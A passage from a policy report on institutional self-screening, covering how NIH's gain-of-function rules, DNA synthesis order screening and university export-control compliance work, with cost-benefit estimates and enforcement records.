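NIH asked institutions to report only the dangerous projects it had missed, so there was no overlap between the two searches from which to estimate how many projects escaped both. Ecologists use such overlap to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that NIH had found 40 dangerous projects and institutions had found 30, with 20 on both lists. The institutions would have caught half of NIH's 40. If they were equally good at catching the rest, their 30 projects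 would be half of the true total, or about 60. Together the two searches would have found 50, so about ten would have escaped both. This estimate would be too low if both searches missed the same kinds of project, which is likely when institutions and agency staff have the same training.

The institutions also had good reason to report as little as possible. A scientist who named her project in June 2025 could expect to lose its funding for an unknown period, with no chance of an exception. In July the American Society for Microbiology led a letter arguing that the suspended research was already under close review, and said that NIH had ignored this. Scientists who agreed could easily persuade themselves that their own work didn't meet the definition, and few would think they were hiding anything.

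### The rules in December 2026

The White House science office approved a policy on 20 July 2026 that replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. NIH's director described it in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

Scientists still make the first judgement about whether their work is dangerous, but more people have to certify or check what they submit. Each institution proposing or supporting federally funded work with dangerous gain-of-function potential must name an official contact who certifies that its applications are accurate. Funding agencies must read the scientists' attestations for every proposal they are considering and look for dangerous work that the scientists and institutions didn't identify. They then send both positive and negative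 attestations to the federal review body and the White House budget office. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also report each year any potentially dangerous projects they fund from other sources.

These steps fix one of the main weaknesses of the older system. Under the 2014 policy, a project outside the list of 15 agents normally left no record that anyone had considered its risks. Now each federally funded proposal should have a signed answer, and the review body can randomly sample the negative ones.

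The cost of giving an honest answer has risen, however.

| Rule | What a scientist could expect if she flagged a project | What could happen if she didn't and someone found out |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 institutional policy | Committee review and, for DURC, a risk mitigation plan | Loss of funding for the project and possibly for other research at the institution |
| 2017 framework | Review by the department, and perhaps a redesign | NIH could refer the project itself |
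| June 2025 order to award holders | Suspension or termination, with no exceptions | NIH could find the project itself and suspend it |
| 2026 policy | Risk assessments and federal review for potentially dangerous work, and no federal money for work that meets the full definition | Loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life-science money |

A scientist who said "this might be DURC" was usually agreeing to extra conditions under the 2014 policy, but under the 2026 policy she may be ending the project. That gives her more reason to describe an experiment in reassuring language, particularly because the definition depends on what experts would consider likely. Heavier penalties for a false answer give her more reason to be candid, provided that audits are likely to detect it.

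The policy is also severe on honest mistakes. If ongoing research unexpectedly meets the definition, the scientist must stop at once and notify her institution and funder within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such a result, she and her institution can both lose their funding, even though recognising it may take expert judgement. To avoid this penalty, a university might flag hundreds of harmless projects, which would slow the review of the few risky ones. The government could reduce both problems by promising lighter penalties to scientists who report an unexpected result late but voluntarily.

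Microbiologists object mostly to the breadth of the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said halting research in such broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted investment in safe facilities and training instead. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 review, four said that gain-of-function research of concern had helped lead to vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. A scientist who believes in those benefits will probably judge a borderline experiment more favourably than a critic would, even if both are honest.

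Much of the system is still new or unfinished. The U.S. government gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, though the policy elsewhere gives departments until January. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create or adapt their review entities, name a contact and write procedures. Projects suspended under the 2025 order must wait for the guidance and the review body.

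NIH is also rewriting the rules for biosafety committees, which many institutions have used as their review entities. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend those rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, which would make committees responsible for more kinds of dangerous work, such as research on unmodified pathogens. It also proposes to remove paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October.

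Private research remains the largest gap, since the policy doesn't bind institutions without federal life-science funding. According to a footnote, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research nationwide would require another law. An interagency group is to consider how to address private funding.

GAO's 2026 review suggests that even a better system could remain hard for outsiders to judge. GAO found that the health department's procedures for assessing risk were consistent with federal biosafety guidance, but it relied on documents and interviews and didn't test whether reviewers catch dangerous proposals. It recommended that the department regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects its agencies support. Officials at ASPR and the CDC supported publishing general information like this, while FDA officials said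 they hadn't done so because nothing required it. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but promised to be open about the scope of such research once the new policy existed.

The 2026 policy requires the review body to publish an annual report on its recommendations to funding agencies, but the body does not have to publish how many negative attestations it audited or how many of those turned out to be wrong.

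## How far does voluntary DNA order screening spread?

Some DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for almost 20 years while competing with companies that didn't, which makes their industry the longest test of self-screening in a competitive market. The largest suppliers screen, but much less is known about the others, despite an often-quoted claim that screening companies hold about 80% of the market.

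### How the voluntary system grew

Outsiders placing test orders have repeatedly found gaps in suppliers' screening, beginning with journalists at *The Guardian* in 2006. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report by the think tank IFP, suggests that the resulting controversy may have pushed governments and companies to act. A US biosecurity advisory board reported on DNA synthesis in 2007.

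In 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members promise to compare the sequences customers order with those of regulated pathogens and toxins, and to check that each customer is legitimate. A company had to demonstrate its screening before joining, which is more than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme required in its early years. But the consortium didn't retest members, so a company could screen less carefully after joining and remain a member.

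The US health department issued its first screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice". Epstein and colleagues write that the industry turned this guidance into its own standards and updated them in 2017. The consortium had agreed on its first protocol before the government published anything, though the companies had reason to expect guidance because the advisory board had already taken up the subject.

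The government took 13 years to revise its guidance. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from a US consortium for engineering biology, argued that the outdated text left companies unsure about key parts of screening. The companies could revise their own protocol at any time, but they still looked to the government to define good screening. This weakens the claim that voluntary rules keep up with science better than laws do.

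The 2023 revision also covers customers and the makers of benchtop machines. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* recommends that anyone who passes on DNA containing a "sequence of concern", roughly a sequence that could contribute to serious harm, verify that the recipient is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer. This includes a university laboratory that sends such material to a collaborator. Machine makers should verify their customers, and their machines should check sequences before making them.

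The UK government published voluntary guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA in October 2024. It commissioned RAND Europe to survey uptake, but no results appear to be public. They would be valuable because the UK guidance has stayed the same since 2024, while the American rules have changed repeatedly.

People interviewed for RAND Europe's study of the European Union said that American and British guidance had influenced multinational suppliers operating in the EU, where no law required screening. The influence was uneven, though, and a small supplier with only local customers has less reason to follow another country's guidance.

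### Where the 80% figure comes from

The IGSC first said in 2009 that its members represented about 80% of the world's gene synthesis market. According to RAND Europe, people have cited the figure widely since, but it remains unverified.

The figure is the members' share of the gene synthesis market, not the share of companies that screen or the share of orders that anyone checks. It excludes the trade in shorter strands and benchtop machines. Reading it as a measure of screening also assumes that every member does what it promised when it joined.

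The 80% share could still be roughly right. One market analysis cited by RAND Europe puts five companies (GenScript, Thermo Fisher, Twist, IDT and Eurofins) at 45–50% of global gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to the IGSC. The other members would need another 30–35% between them to reach 80%. But both the market and the membership have changed a lot since 2009, so the share has probably changed too.

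Known screening looks much less widespread when measured by number of companies. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which makes a free screening tool, keeps a map of DNA suppliers. When RAND Europe used it, the map listed 1,000 companies in 81 countries. IBBIS knew that 69 of them screened and 16 didn't. The practices of the other 915 were largely unknown.

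| What one counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis market held by IGSC members | The consortium's own claim, from 2009 | About 80% |
| Gene synthesis revenue of the five largest members | A market analyst's estimate | 45–50% |
| Companies known to screen, out of all on the map | 69 of 1,000 | 7% |
| Companies known to screen, out of those with known practices | 69 of 85 | 81% |
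| Companies that screen, if all the unknown ones do | 984 of 1,000 | 98% |

The 81% in the fourth row is close to the consortium's figure by coincidence and doesn't support it. Companies have more reason to disclose their practices if they screen, so the 85 companies with known practices are a poor guide to the other 915.

The market figure is more useful for estimating how many ordinary orders pass through a company that screens, and the company figures for estimating how many suppliers do not screen. Both could be accurate if a few dozen large companies sell most of the world's synthetic DNA and hundreds of small ones sell the rest.

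Monrad and colleagues' 2030 target counts companies and is therefore far more demanding than a target of 80% of the market. Based on the IBBIS numbers, meeting it would require at least 732 more companies to start screening or disclose that they already do.

A survey of a random 100 of the 915 companies would narrow the uncertainty. If all of them answered truthfully, the result would normally be within about ten percentage points of the true share, though getting them to answer would be hard. Zakaria and colleagues also prefer to treat adoption as a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no question, since a company that checks customers but not sequences is doing part of the screening.

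### What suppliers say about their screening

In 2024, Kane and Parker published the best-known interviews with DNA suppliers, covering companies inside and outside the consortium. RAND Europe draws on them to describe an industry where screening varies mainly by company size. Large international suppliers tend to have formal screening processes, while smaller and more specialised ones may make limited checks or decide case by case. Most orders pass the automated check without delay. When software flags an order and a person has to review it, the customer may wait longer, which matters most for urgent or unusual work.

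The better screening among consortium members may have causes other than membership. The best-known members are large companies with compliance staff and reputations to protect, and the entry test kept out companies that couldn't screen. Separating the effect of membership from the effect of size would require following similar companies before and after they joined. Suppliers with weak screening had the least reason to talk to interviewers, so the real gap between large and small companies could be wider than it appears from the interviews.

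Even members don't all screen alike. RAND Europe reports that each keeps its own database of sequences to flag, and that they handle flagged orders differently. Two members could therefore both keep their promise to screen and still reach different decisions about the same order. IBBIS has set up an expert group to agree on which sequences are worrying and to make the companies' practices more alike.

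Reporting is another weak point. The suppliers RAND Europe interviewed had contacts in Britain and the United States for reporting concerning orders, but they didn't know whom to tell in the EU. They also didn't know what the authorities did with reports. A consortium can't easily fix this by itself, because only a government can decide which official receives a report and what that official may do with it.

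RAND Europe estimates that companies currently reject less than 0.001% of orders, or fewer than one in 100,000. This rate doesn't show how well screening works, because nobody knows how many orders should have been rejected, though supporters can cite it as evidence that screening hardly bothers legitimate scientists. RAND Europe expects companies to become more cautious once they face legal risk for shipping something they shouldn't. It assumes they would then wrongly reject 0.01% to 0.11% of screened orders, at least ten times today's rate but still only about one order in 900 at the top of the range.

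Suppliers also have legal reasons to screen. EBRC points out that a company that doesn't screen may unknowingly ship a prohibited sequence and break national rules or international agreements. The "voluntary" system therefore has some legal backing for those sequences, but the incentive to screen is weaker for potentially harmful sequences that no law mentions. RAND Europe, citing EBRC, reports that screening companies cluster in certain countries, reflecting differences in guidance, regulation and market incentives.

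GEN's June 2026 *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, addressed to Congress, gives a more flattering explanation, that many of the largest suppliers screen and record orders because they understand their role in keeping public trust. Both explanations are probably true of a company like Twist, but they apply less strongly to a company that few people have heard of.

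### Asking buyers to choose suppliers that screen

A government can influence suppliers without regulating them by telling its own institutions which ones to buy from. California did this in 2022 with AB 1963, which requires California State University to write guidance for buying synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from suppliers that take steps to prevent misuse. The law only requests the same of the University of California, which has unusual independence under the state constitution.

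AB 1963 does not require suppliers to screen. If the law works, it does so by making screening a selling point with two very large customers, the university systems. The two systems keep a shared list of suppliers, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* links to it. Comparing the share of DNA that campuses bought from listed companies before and after the law would be a good test of such rules, but those figures do not appear to be public.

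The White House's April 2024 screening framework required federal funding agencies to make their life-science grantees buy only from suppliers that followed its rules. Suppliers certified their own compliance in a public statement. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025.

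Nine days later, President Trump's order on biological research directed the White House science office to revise or replace it. Epstein and colleagues describe the funding requirement as "countermanded". AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* presents the order as progress because it called for enforcement mechanisms that the framework had lacked. Both accounts are partly right. The replacement was stricter, but NTI notes that it arrived 15 months after the order's deadline. Meanwhile, suppliers had to decide whether to keep preparing for rules that might never return.

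The framework had some influence before it took effect. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a notice to customers, urged them to learn the requirements and warned that rules for short strands would become stricter in October 2026. Eurofins belongs to the IGSC and had already promised to screen, so its notice doesn't show that the framework persuaded anyone to start. The useful evidence would be a count of small suppliers that began screening between April 2024 and April 2025 to keep federally funded customers, but nobody seems to have made one.

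The November 2026 policy restores the funding condition. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Purchasing offices will be able to check the list instead of relying on a company's own statement. The list should also make it possible, for the first time, to track how many suppliers qualify each year.

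Whether screening reaches private and foreign customers depends on suppliers' choices. Hopkins argues that American rules could spread screening around the world, because foreign companies will want to keep their American buyers. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes suppliers will screen all their customers. Screening everyone may well be simpler for a company that has already bought the software and trained its staff. But the company can still save staff time by reviewing only the flagged orders it is required to review.

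### What RAND Europe's model can and can't show

To estimate what guidance, a funding condition or a law would be worth to the EU in a given year, RAND Europe's cost–benefit model multiplies several numbers together. In simplified form, the calculation is

benefit = q × s × r × H

Here q is the chance of a biological disaster that year, s is the chance that it starts in the EU with an order for synthetic DNA, r is the chance that the policy prevents it, and H is the harm the disaster would do.

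RAND Europe sets q at about 1% in 2027 for an event on the scale of COVID-19, based partly on a survey of experts, and assumes it rises as the DNA market grows. It estimates the harm to the EU from such an event at €12 trillion to €28 trillion. If, for illustration, s is 1%, r is 35% and H is €20 trillion, the expected benefit is €700 million a year, even though the policy would prevent a disaster only about once in 29,000 years. Small changes in such low probabilities can therefore change the result by hundreds of millions of euros.

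The full model has more than 200 uncertain inputs and also covers smaller outbreaks, attacks on agriculture and localised incidents. RAND Europe ran it 1,000 times with different values and averaged the results.

| Policy | Average yearly cost | Average yearly benefit | Average yearly net benefit | Net benefit in 2036 | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | €193 million | 1% |
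| Funding condition | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | €1.1 billion | 6% |
| Law | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | €4.6 billion | 35% |

The study's summary presents the larger net figures as yearly benefits over ten years, but the detailed results show that they are for 2036 alone. The averages are about a quarter to a third lower. The three policies rank in the same order either way.

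All these benefits are additional to current practice. The €140 million is what new EU guidance might add in a market where the big companies already screen, so critics of self-governance can't cite it as the total value of voluntary screening. The model doesn't estimate how much worse things would be if the IGSC had never existed.

The costs help to explain why screening spreads unevenly. RAND Europe estimates that a law would raise the full cost of ordering synthetic DNA by about 20% if suppliers passed on all their screening costs. DNA usually makes up less than 1% of a research budget, so total research costs would rise by at most 0.2%. Laboratories would hardly notice if all suppliers raised their prices together, but a supplier that raised them alone could lose business. RAND Europe warns that its cost estimates are probably too high. For example, it assumes that checking each flagged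 order costs €100, while some companies say they check a customer for $20.

The model's weakest part is its treatment of compliance, which matters most for the argument over voluntary screening. RAND Europe chose a compliance rate for each policy, using interviews and market research, and those rates feed into r. A law does better than guidance in the results largely because RAND Europe assumed that more companies would comply with it. That assumption is reasonable, but the model can't test it, so the €3.5 billion figure isn't evidence that mandates raise compliance.

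Using the model, RAND Europe calculates that mandatory screening would stop being worthwhile in 2036 if fewer than 20% complied. A law could therefore be widely ignored and still be worthwhile, provided that the model's other assumptions hold.

| Assumption | RAND Europe's estimate | Where a law stops being worthwhile in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a COVID-scale event in 2027 | About 1% | Below 0.06% |
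| Harm to the EU from such an event | €12–28 trillion | Below €1 trillion |
| EU research that stops or moves abroad | 0.6% | Above 11% |

RAND Europe found each of these limits by changing one assumption and leaving the others as they were. Although each limit looks far away, the assumptions could be wrong together. If disasters were five times less likely than the experts thought and compliance was also poor, the law could fail the cost-benefit test well before either number reached its own limit. Costs exceeded benefits in about 7% of the simulations, mostly because the randomly drawn chance of disaster was low.

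The model assumes that screening would stop almost all accidents in laboratories that lack approval to handle dangerous pathogens. On that assumption, preventing accidents accounts for €1.8 billion of the €4.1 billion average yearly benefit of a law. The assumption deserves more doubt than it usually gets, since no supplier's records could show whether a refused order would have led to an accident.

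### From guidance to law

California has gone furthest. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed AB 1864, which covers companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state or sell them to customers there. Unlike the federal policy, the law applies whether or not the customer has a federal grant. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) records that the Assembly's last floor session on the bill took 47 seconds and that the vote was 77 to 0.

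California's *AB 1864* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a company to follow the federal framework as revised in September 2024 and to post a public statement that it does. The act makes anything the framework says a supplier "should" do a requirement, but leaves what is "encouraged" as advice. The federal government wrote the framework as a condition for grants, and the White House published its replacement five weeks after California made it law.

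The act also keeps that 2024 version as the standard, regardless of later federal documents, unless the state legislature amends the law. A president therefore can't weaken California's rules by withdrawing a policy, as happened in 2025. But a supplier with federally funded customers in California will have to meet both the 2024 framework and the 2026 policy, which will add to suppliers' uncertainty about how much screening is enough.

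A violation can cost up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a full year. If a company thought there was a 10% chance of paying the maximum, it would expect to lose about $180,000, which might be enough to persuade a small supplier to screen. But only the state attorney general can sue, and the act creates no inspections or test orders, so the chance of detection could be well below 10%. Most new California laws take effect on 1 January, and the parts of the framework that were due from 13 October 2026 don't apply in the state until a year after that date.

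Gammack credits California for acting but warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer. He prefers S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced in early 2026. It would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would direct federal agencies to set up a national framework. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

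Neither bill had passed by 12 November 2026. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. The bills lapse if they haven't passed by then, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In NTI's version, the Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year of passage and review them every two years, while NIST would test the screening software. A law would be harder to undo than the November policy, which a future administration can revise without Congress.

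The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its draft Biotech Act, which would apply directly in every EU member state. Negotiations were still under way when RAND Europe wrote its 2026 study, and the scope of the rules, their enforcement and their relationship to export controls were unsettled. RAND Europe expects national authorities to carry out inspections and impose penalties, as they do under other EU security laws.

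| Measure | Whom it binds | What backs it up | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Companies that choose to join | An entry test | In use since 2009 |
| UK guidance | Nobody | Advice only | Published October 2024 |
| AB 1963 | California State University, as a buyer | State law, with no duty on suppliers | In force |
| US policy of November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science money, and their suppliers | NIST tests, loss of funding | Phased in until October 2027 |
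| AB 1864 | Companies making or selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in California | Public statements, fines of up to $5,000 a day | Signed 30 September 2026 |
| S. 3741 | Suppliers in the US market | Federal law | Not passed by 12 November 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers and professional users in the EU | National inspections and penalties, if negotiators agree | Under negotiation in 2026 |

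A European screening law wouldn't guarantee that companies complied. The EU already requires sellers of chemicals that can be used in explosives to check their customers, keep records and report suspicious purchases, much as a DNA supplier would have to. RAND Europe notes that evaluations of earlier versions of those rules found that some businesses didn't know about them and that countries differed widely in how much effort they put into enforcing them.

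## Do legal penalties make universities comply with export controls?

US export controls are legally binding on universities, and violations can lead to fines, the loss of export privileges and, in serious cases, prison. The controls still depend on self-screening, because the university has to recognise for itself that a project, a visitor or a parcel needs a licence. The law requires the licence and certain records, but the government mostly only recommends the rest of an internal compliance programme, such as a manual, training, risk assessments and audits.

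The State Department controls exports of military items and related technical data. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls exports of less sensitive military items and of "dual-use" items, such as some lasers, chemicals and pathogens, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether an export needs a licence generally depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

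### How a university screens a project, a visitor and a parcel

GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) describes the practices of nine unnamed research universities. At all nine, lead researchers send their proposals to a grants and contracts office, which flags possible problems for an export control officer or another reviewer. Seven also use a questionnaire that covers export controls.

Suppose an engineering professor proposes to develop a satellite sensor for a company that wants to keep the results secret. The university's export control officer works out which control list covers the sensor and whether anyone on the team needs a licence. She and the professor then write a technology control plan, which sets out who may enter the laboratory, how the team will protect its data and what training team members need.

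A project can also become controlled after it has started. Only five of the nine universities described ways of checking for this. One checked timecards to find foreign researchers who had begun charging hours to a controlled project, while another relied on the lead researcher to report any changes.

To screen a visitor, the officer runs the person's name through software that searches government lists of restricted people and organisations. If the visitor will see controlled technology, nationality matters too. Commerce considers only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while State considers multiple nationalities. A scholar with Iranian and Canadian citizenship could therefore count as Canadian for Commerce and as both for State. Four of the nine universities checked every foreign visitor against the lists, four checked some, and one checked none.

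Shipping items abroad requires different checks. Before a biologist can send a vial of virus to another country, the university has to classify the virus, find out whether it needs a licence for that destination, and screen everyone involved, including any intermediaries. It should repeat the screening just before shipping, because the government updates its lists. It may also have to file details of the export electronically, and it must keep its records for five years. At some of the universities GAO visited, staff who handled shipping, purchasing or gifts screened names by hand, in one case because they had no access to the export control officer's software.

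### The exemption for fundamental research

Most university research doesn't need an export licence, because export controls don't apply to fundamental research. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and widely share the results, and if they haven't accepted secrecy restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Foreign students can generally take part in it without a licence. Universities also don't need a licence to share information that is already public or to teach the courses in their catalogues.

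Licence figures give some idea of how much the exemption removes from licensing. From 2014 to 2018, US universities sent the two departments 1,277 licence applications, or about 255 a year, although the country had more than 1.2 million foreign students in 2018. Even if all the applications had come from the 292 universities that spent more than $15 million a year on research, each would have averaged less than one a year. The departments approved about three-quarters of the applications and denied fewer than 15. However, these figures don't include cases where universities should have applied but didn't.

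The exemption covers information rather than objects, so a scientist who plans to publish everything about a virus may still need a licence to ship the virus itself. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner made a similar point in *Universities Beware Export Controls May Be Broader Than You Think*, after Princeton got into trouble for shipping pathogens.

A project also loses the exemption if the researchers accept limits on publishing the results. University associations told GAO that the Defense Department was increasingly putting such limits into contracts for work that universities considered fundamental research. The department acknowledged that some of its officials had misinterpreted that term. It finished new guidance in August 2025, but GAO reports that by March 2026 it had taken no steps to send it to the relevant officials. Compliance offices have good reason to complain about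 unclear rules, since government staff have disagreed about what the exemption covers.

### What GAO found at nine universities

GAO picked 35 of the 292 universities, which varied in size, region and funding sources. It then visited nine of the 35, partly because their officials were available. It interviewed about 80 people and compared their answers with eight elements of a good compliance programme from the two departments' guidelines.

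Nine universities are too few to represent the whole country, and those that met with government auditors may be better organised than most. GAO also didn't check that the universities did what their officials described, so its findings are better evidence of adoption than of implementation.

| Element | Fully in place at the six larger universities | Fully in place at the three smallest | GAO's view |
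|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | 6 | 1 | Strong |
| Authorising exports and tracking controlled items | 6 | 2 | Strong |
| Recordkeeping | 6 | 3 | Strong |
| Procedures for reporting violations | 6 | 3 | Strong |
| Risk assessment | 5 | 0 | Gap |
| Training | 6 | 1 | Gap |
| Internal audits | 5 | 0 | Gap |
| Compliance manual | 4 | 1 | Gap |

The larger universities each spent more than $250 million a year on research. Management commitment and training have the same scores in the table, but GAO rated them differently because the two universities that fell short on management commitment had some in place, while the two that fell short on training provided no formal training.

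The university with the lowest research spending, under $30 million a year, had no export control officer. Its researchers used controlled items, but it had no system for tracking those items and no technology control plans. Even so, its officials told GAO that they had enough resources. Officials at seven of the other eight universities said the same, and those at the remaining one complained about a lack of authority.

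These answers are some evidence against the view that institutions lack the means to comply. Officials may have been reluctant to criticise their employer in front of auditors, or thought a small programme was enough for a few controlled projects. But a university that has never assessed its risks would find it hard to judge how many resources it needs.

GAO also examined the public websites of 100 randomly chosen universities, a broader but much weaker measure of compliance. Of the larger universities, 73% named an export control officer or similar official on their sites, compared with 33% of the smaller ones. Among the smaller universities, 14 of the 30 public ones named such an official, but only 4 of the 25 private ones did. Of all 100 sites, 54 explained the penalties for breaking the rules, but only 25 explained when to report a possible violation. Some universities may have kept this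 information on internal sites that GAO couldn't see.

### Why so few universities look for unknown problems

Recordkeeping and reporting procedures deal with exports and violations that someone already knows about. Risk assessments and audits are meant to find problems that nobody has reported, and only five of the nine universities fully had either. Monitoring projects after they start serves the same purpose and was the least common of the authorisation and tracking practices GAO reviewed. Manuals fit this pattern less well because they mostly record a university's existing procedures.

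One explanation is that the law requires records, which an investigator may ask to see, but nobody outside the university is likely to ask for its risk assessment. The guidance may also be part of the reason, because State's guidelines didn't cover risk assessments until December 2022, and a university could have followed them until then without doing one. That can't explain the missing audits, which both departments already recommended.

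Universities might also avoid audits because finding an unlicensed export would force them to decide whether to report themselves. GAO's interviews can't show whether anyone actually reasoned this way.

Universities that audit their compliance do find mistakes. At one, an official checks a sample of research awards every month and finds an error every few months, such as an unscreened foreign partner. At another, an audit helped the export control officer get more money for a system that tracks research projects. Universities without audits presumably make similar mistakes without knowing it. All nine universities had procedures for reporting violations, but only three had ever disclosed one to the government.

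In 2006 GAO concluded that the State and Commerce Departments hadn't fully assessed how controlled information might reach foreign nationals through university research. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* pointed out that GAO hadn't identified a single violation. That is a fair objection to GAO's alarming tone, but it isn't strong evidence of compliance if nobody had fully assessed where violations might occur.

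Sixteen years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) found that Commerce still hadn't identified risk factors to help it decide which universities to approach. The Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities and the FBI had given its field offices some direction, but each agency relied on a single risk factor. GAO assessed where agencies offered briefings and advice, not how often they investigated, though the agencies described this outreach as a key part of enforcement.

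In June 2022, Commerce launched an academic outreach initiative that assigns agents to selected universities. It had approached more than 20 universities by August 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says*. That is a small share of the 292 universities on GAO's list, but a sensible number if their research was the riskiest.

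### What universities disclose

In voluntary self-disclosure, an exporter tells the government about its own violation, usually hoping for a lower penalty. BIS's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) summarises ten years of these disclosures from academic institutions.

| Type of violation | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| Unlicensed exports of chemicals, microorganisms or toxins | At least 12 |
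| Exports to organisations on the Entity List, Commerce's list of restricted foreign parties | At least 9 |
| Deemed exports, where foreign staff or students received controlled technology | At least 9 |
| Failure to file export information, with undervalued goods | 6 |
| Missing or incomplete records | 3 |
| Misuse of the exception for temporary exports | 2 |

There were at least 41 disclosures, or about four a year nationwide, assuming none appears in two categories. The biological cases included vials of dengue virus and samples of the fungus that causes rice blast. Four of the deemed export cases involved Iranian nationals.

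The counts probably reflect which violations are easiest to find. A parcel has a label, a courier and a receipt, so an officer can discover years later that it needed a licence, but a conversation in a laboratory leaves no such records. So although universities disclosed fewer deemed exports than biological shipments, deemed export violations aren't necessarily rarer.

BIS attributes most of the violations to ignorance or confusion. Researchers didn't know that a small vial could need a licence, or misunderstood the rules on sharing technology with foreign colleagues. Some universities screened the buyer but not the final user, or screened when the order arrived but not again before shipping. These cases support the argument for better guidance, although a university that wants leniency has a strong incentive to describe its violation as an honest mistake, and people who break the rules deliberately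 seldom report themselves.

After disclosing violations, universities introduced training, hired compliance staff, bought screening software and began regular internal audits. Disclosure thus led some to fill the gaps that GAO had found elsewhere. BIS doesn't report how many took each step or whether they had fewer violations later. Researchers have studied whether firms improved after disclosing environmental violations, but there doesn't seem to be a similar study of universities and export controls.

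Disclosure can lower a penalty in several ways. BIS's guidelines generally halve the starting amount of a fine when the exporter reports the violation. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Announces Further Updates to OEE's Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process for Minor Violations* (2024) describes a fast track for minor violations, which covers good-faith misreadings of the rules. An exporter can also earn credit towards a future case by reporting someone else's violation, according to the same law firm's *New U.S. Department of Commerce Policy Further Incentivizes Disclosures* (2023).

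The Justice Department, which handles criminal cases, adopted a similar policy for companies in March 2026. It will generally decline to prosecute a company that discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) shows that the timing of disclosure matters. Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, disclosed sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer only when press coverage was imminent. It avoided prosecution but paid about $976,000.

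These discounts make it safer for a university to audit itself. But they reduce only the size of the penalty, so a university that thinks it has almost no chance of being caught still saves money by not reporting its violations.

### What universities have paid

Commerce's published settlements with universities include three that show how lenient it has been.

| University and year | Violation | Did it disclose? | Penalty |
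|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Lowell, 2013 | Two shipments, worth about $204,000, to Pakistan's space agency, which was on the Entity List | The order doesn't mention disclosure | $100,000, suspended for two years, then waived if there were no new violations |
| Princeton, 2021 | 37 shipments of animal pathogens, worth about $27,000 | Yes | $54,000, two audits and two progress reports |
| Indiana, 2024 | 42 violations involving fruit flies with a gene for part of the toxin ricin | Yes | No fine, but training, two talks and a suspended export ban |

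Only Princeton definitely had to pay anything. BIS's *Order Relating to University of Massachusetts at Lowell* excused that university from paying its $100,000 penalty if it committed no further violations. Indiana could in theory have been fined about $365,000 per violation, or more than $15 million in all. BIS (2024) said that the modified flies had never endangered public health, and credited the university's disclosure and cooperation. According to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Issues Administrative Penalty on Indiana University*, the university's own export control office had found the shipments. Lower penalties for disclosure therefore most benefit universities that already employ someone who can spot a violation.

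The conditions attached to a settlement may matter more than the fine. BIS's *Princeton University Resolves Allegations of Export Law Violations with Administrative Settlement* (2021) records that Princeton agreed to one internal and one external audit. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty, Audit Requirement Imposed on University for Unlicensed Exports* explains that if these uncovered further violations, Princeton had to send BIS a detailed plan for correcting them. The settlement therefore required Princeton to do audits that guidelines only recommend. Four of GAO's nine universities either did no such audits or followed only part of the guidelines' recommendations on them.

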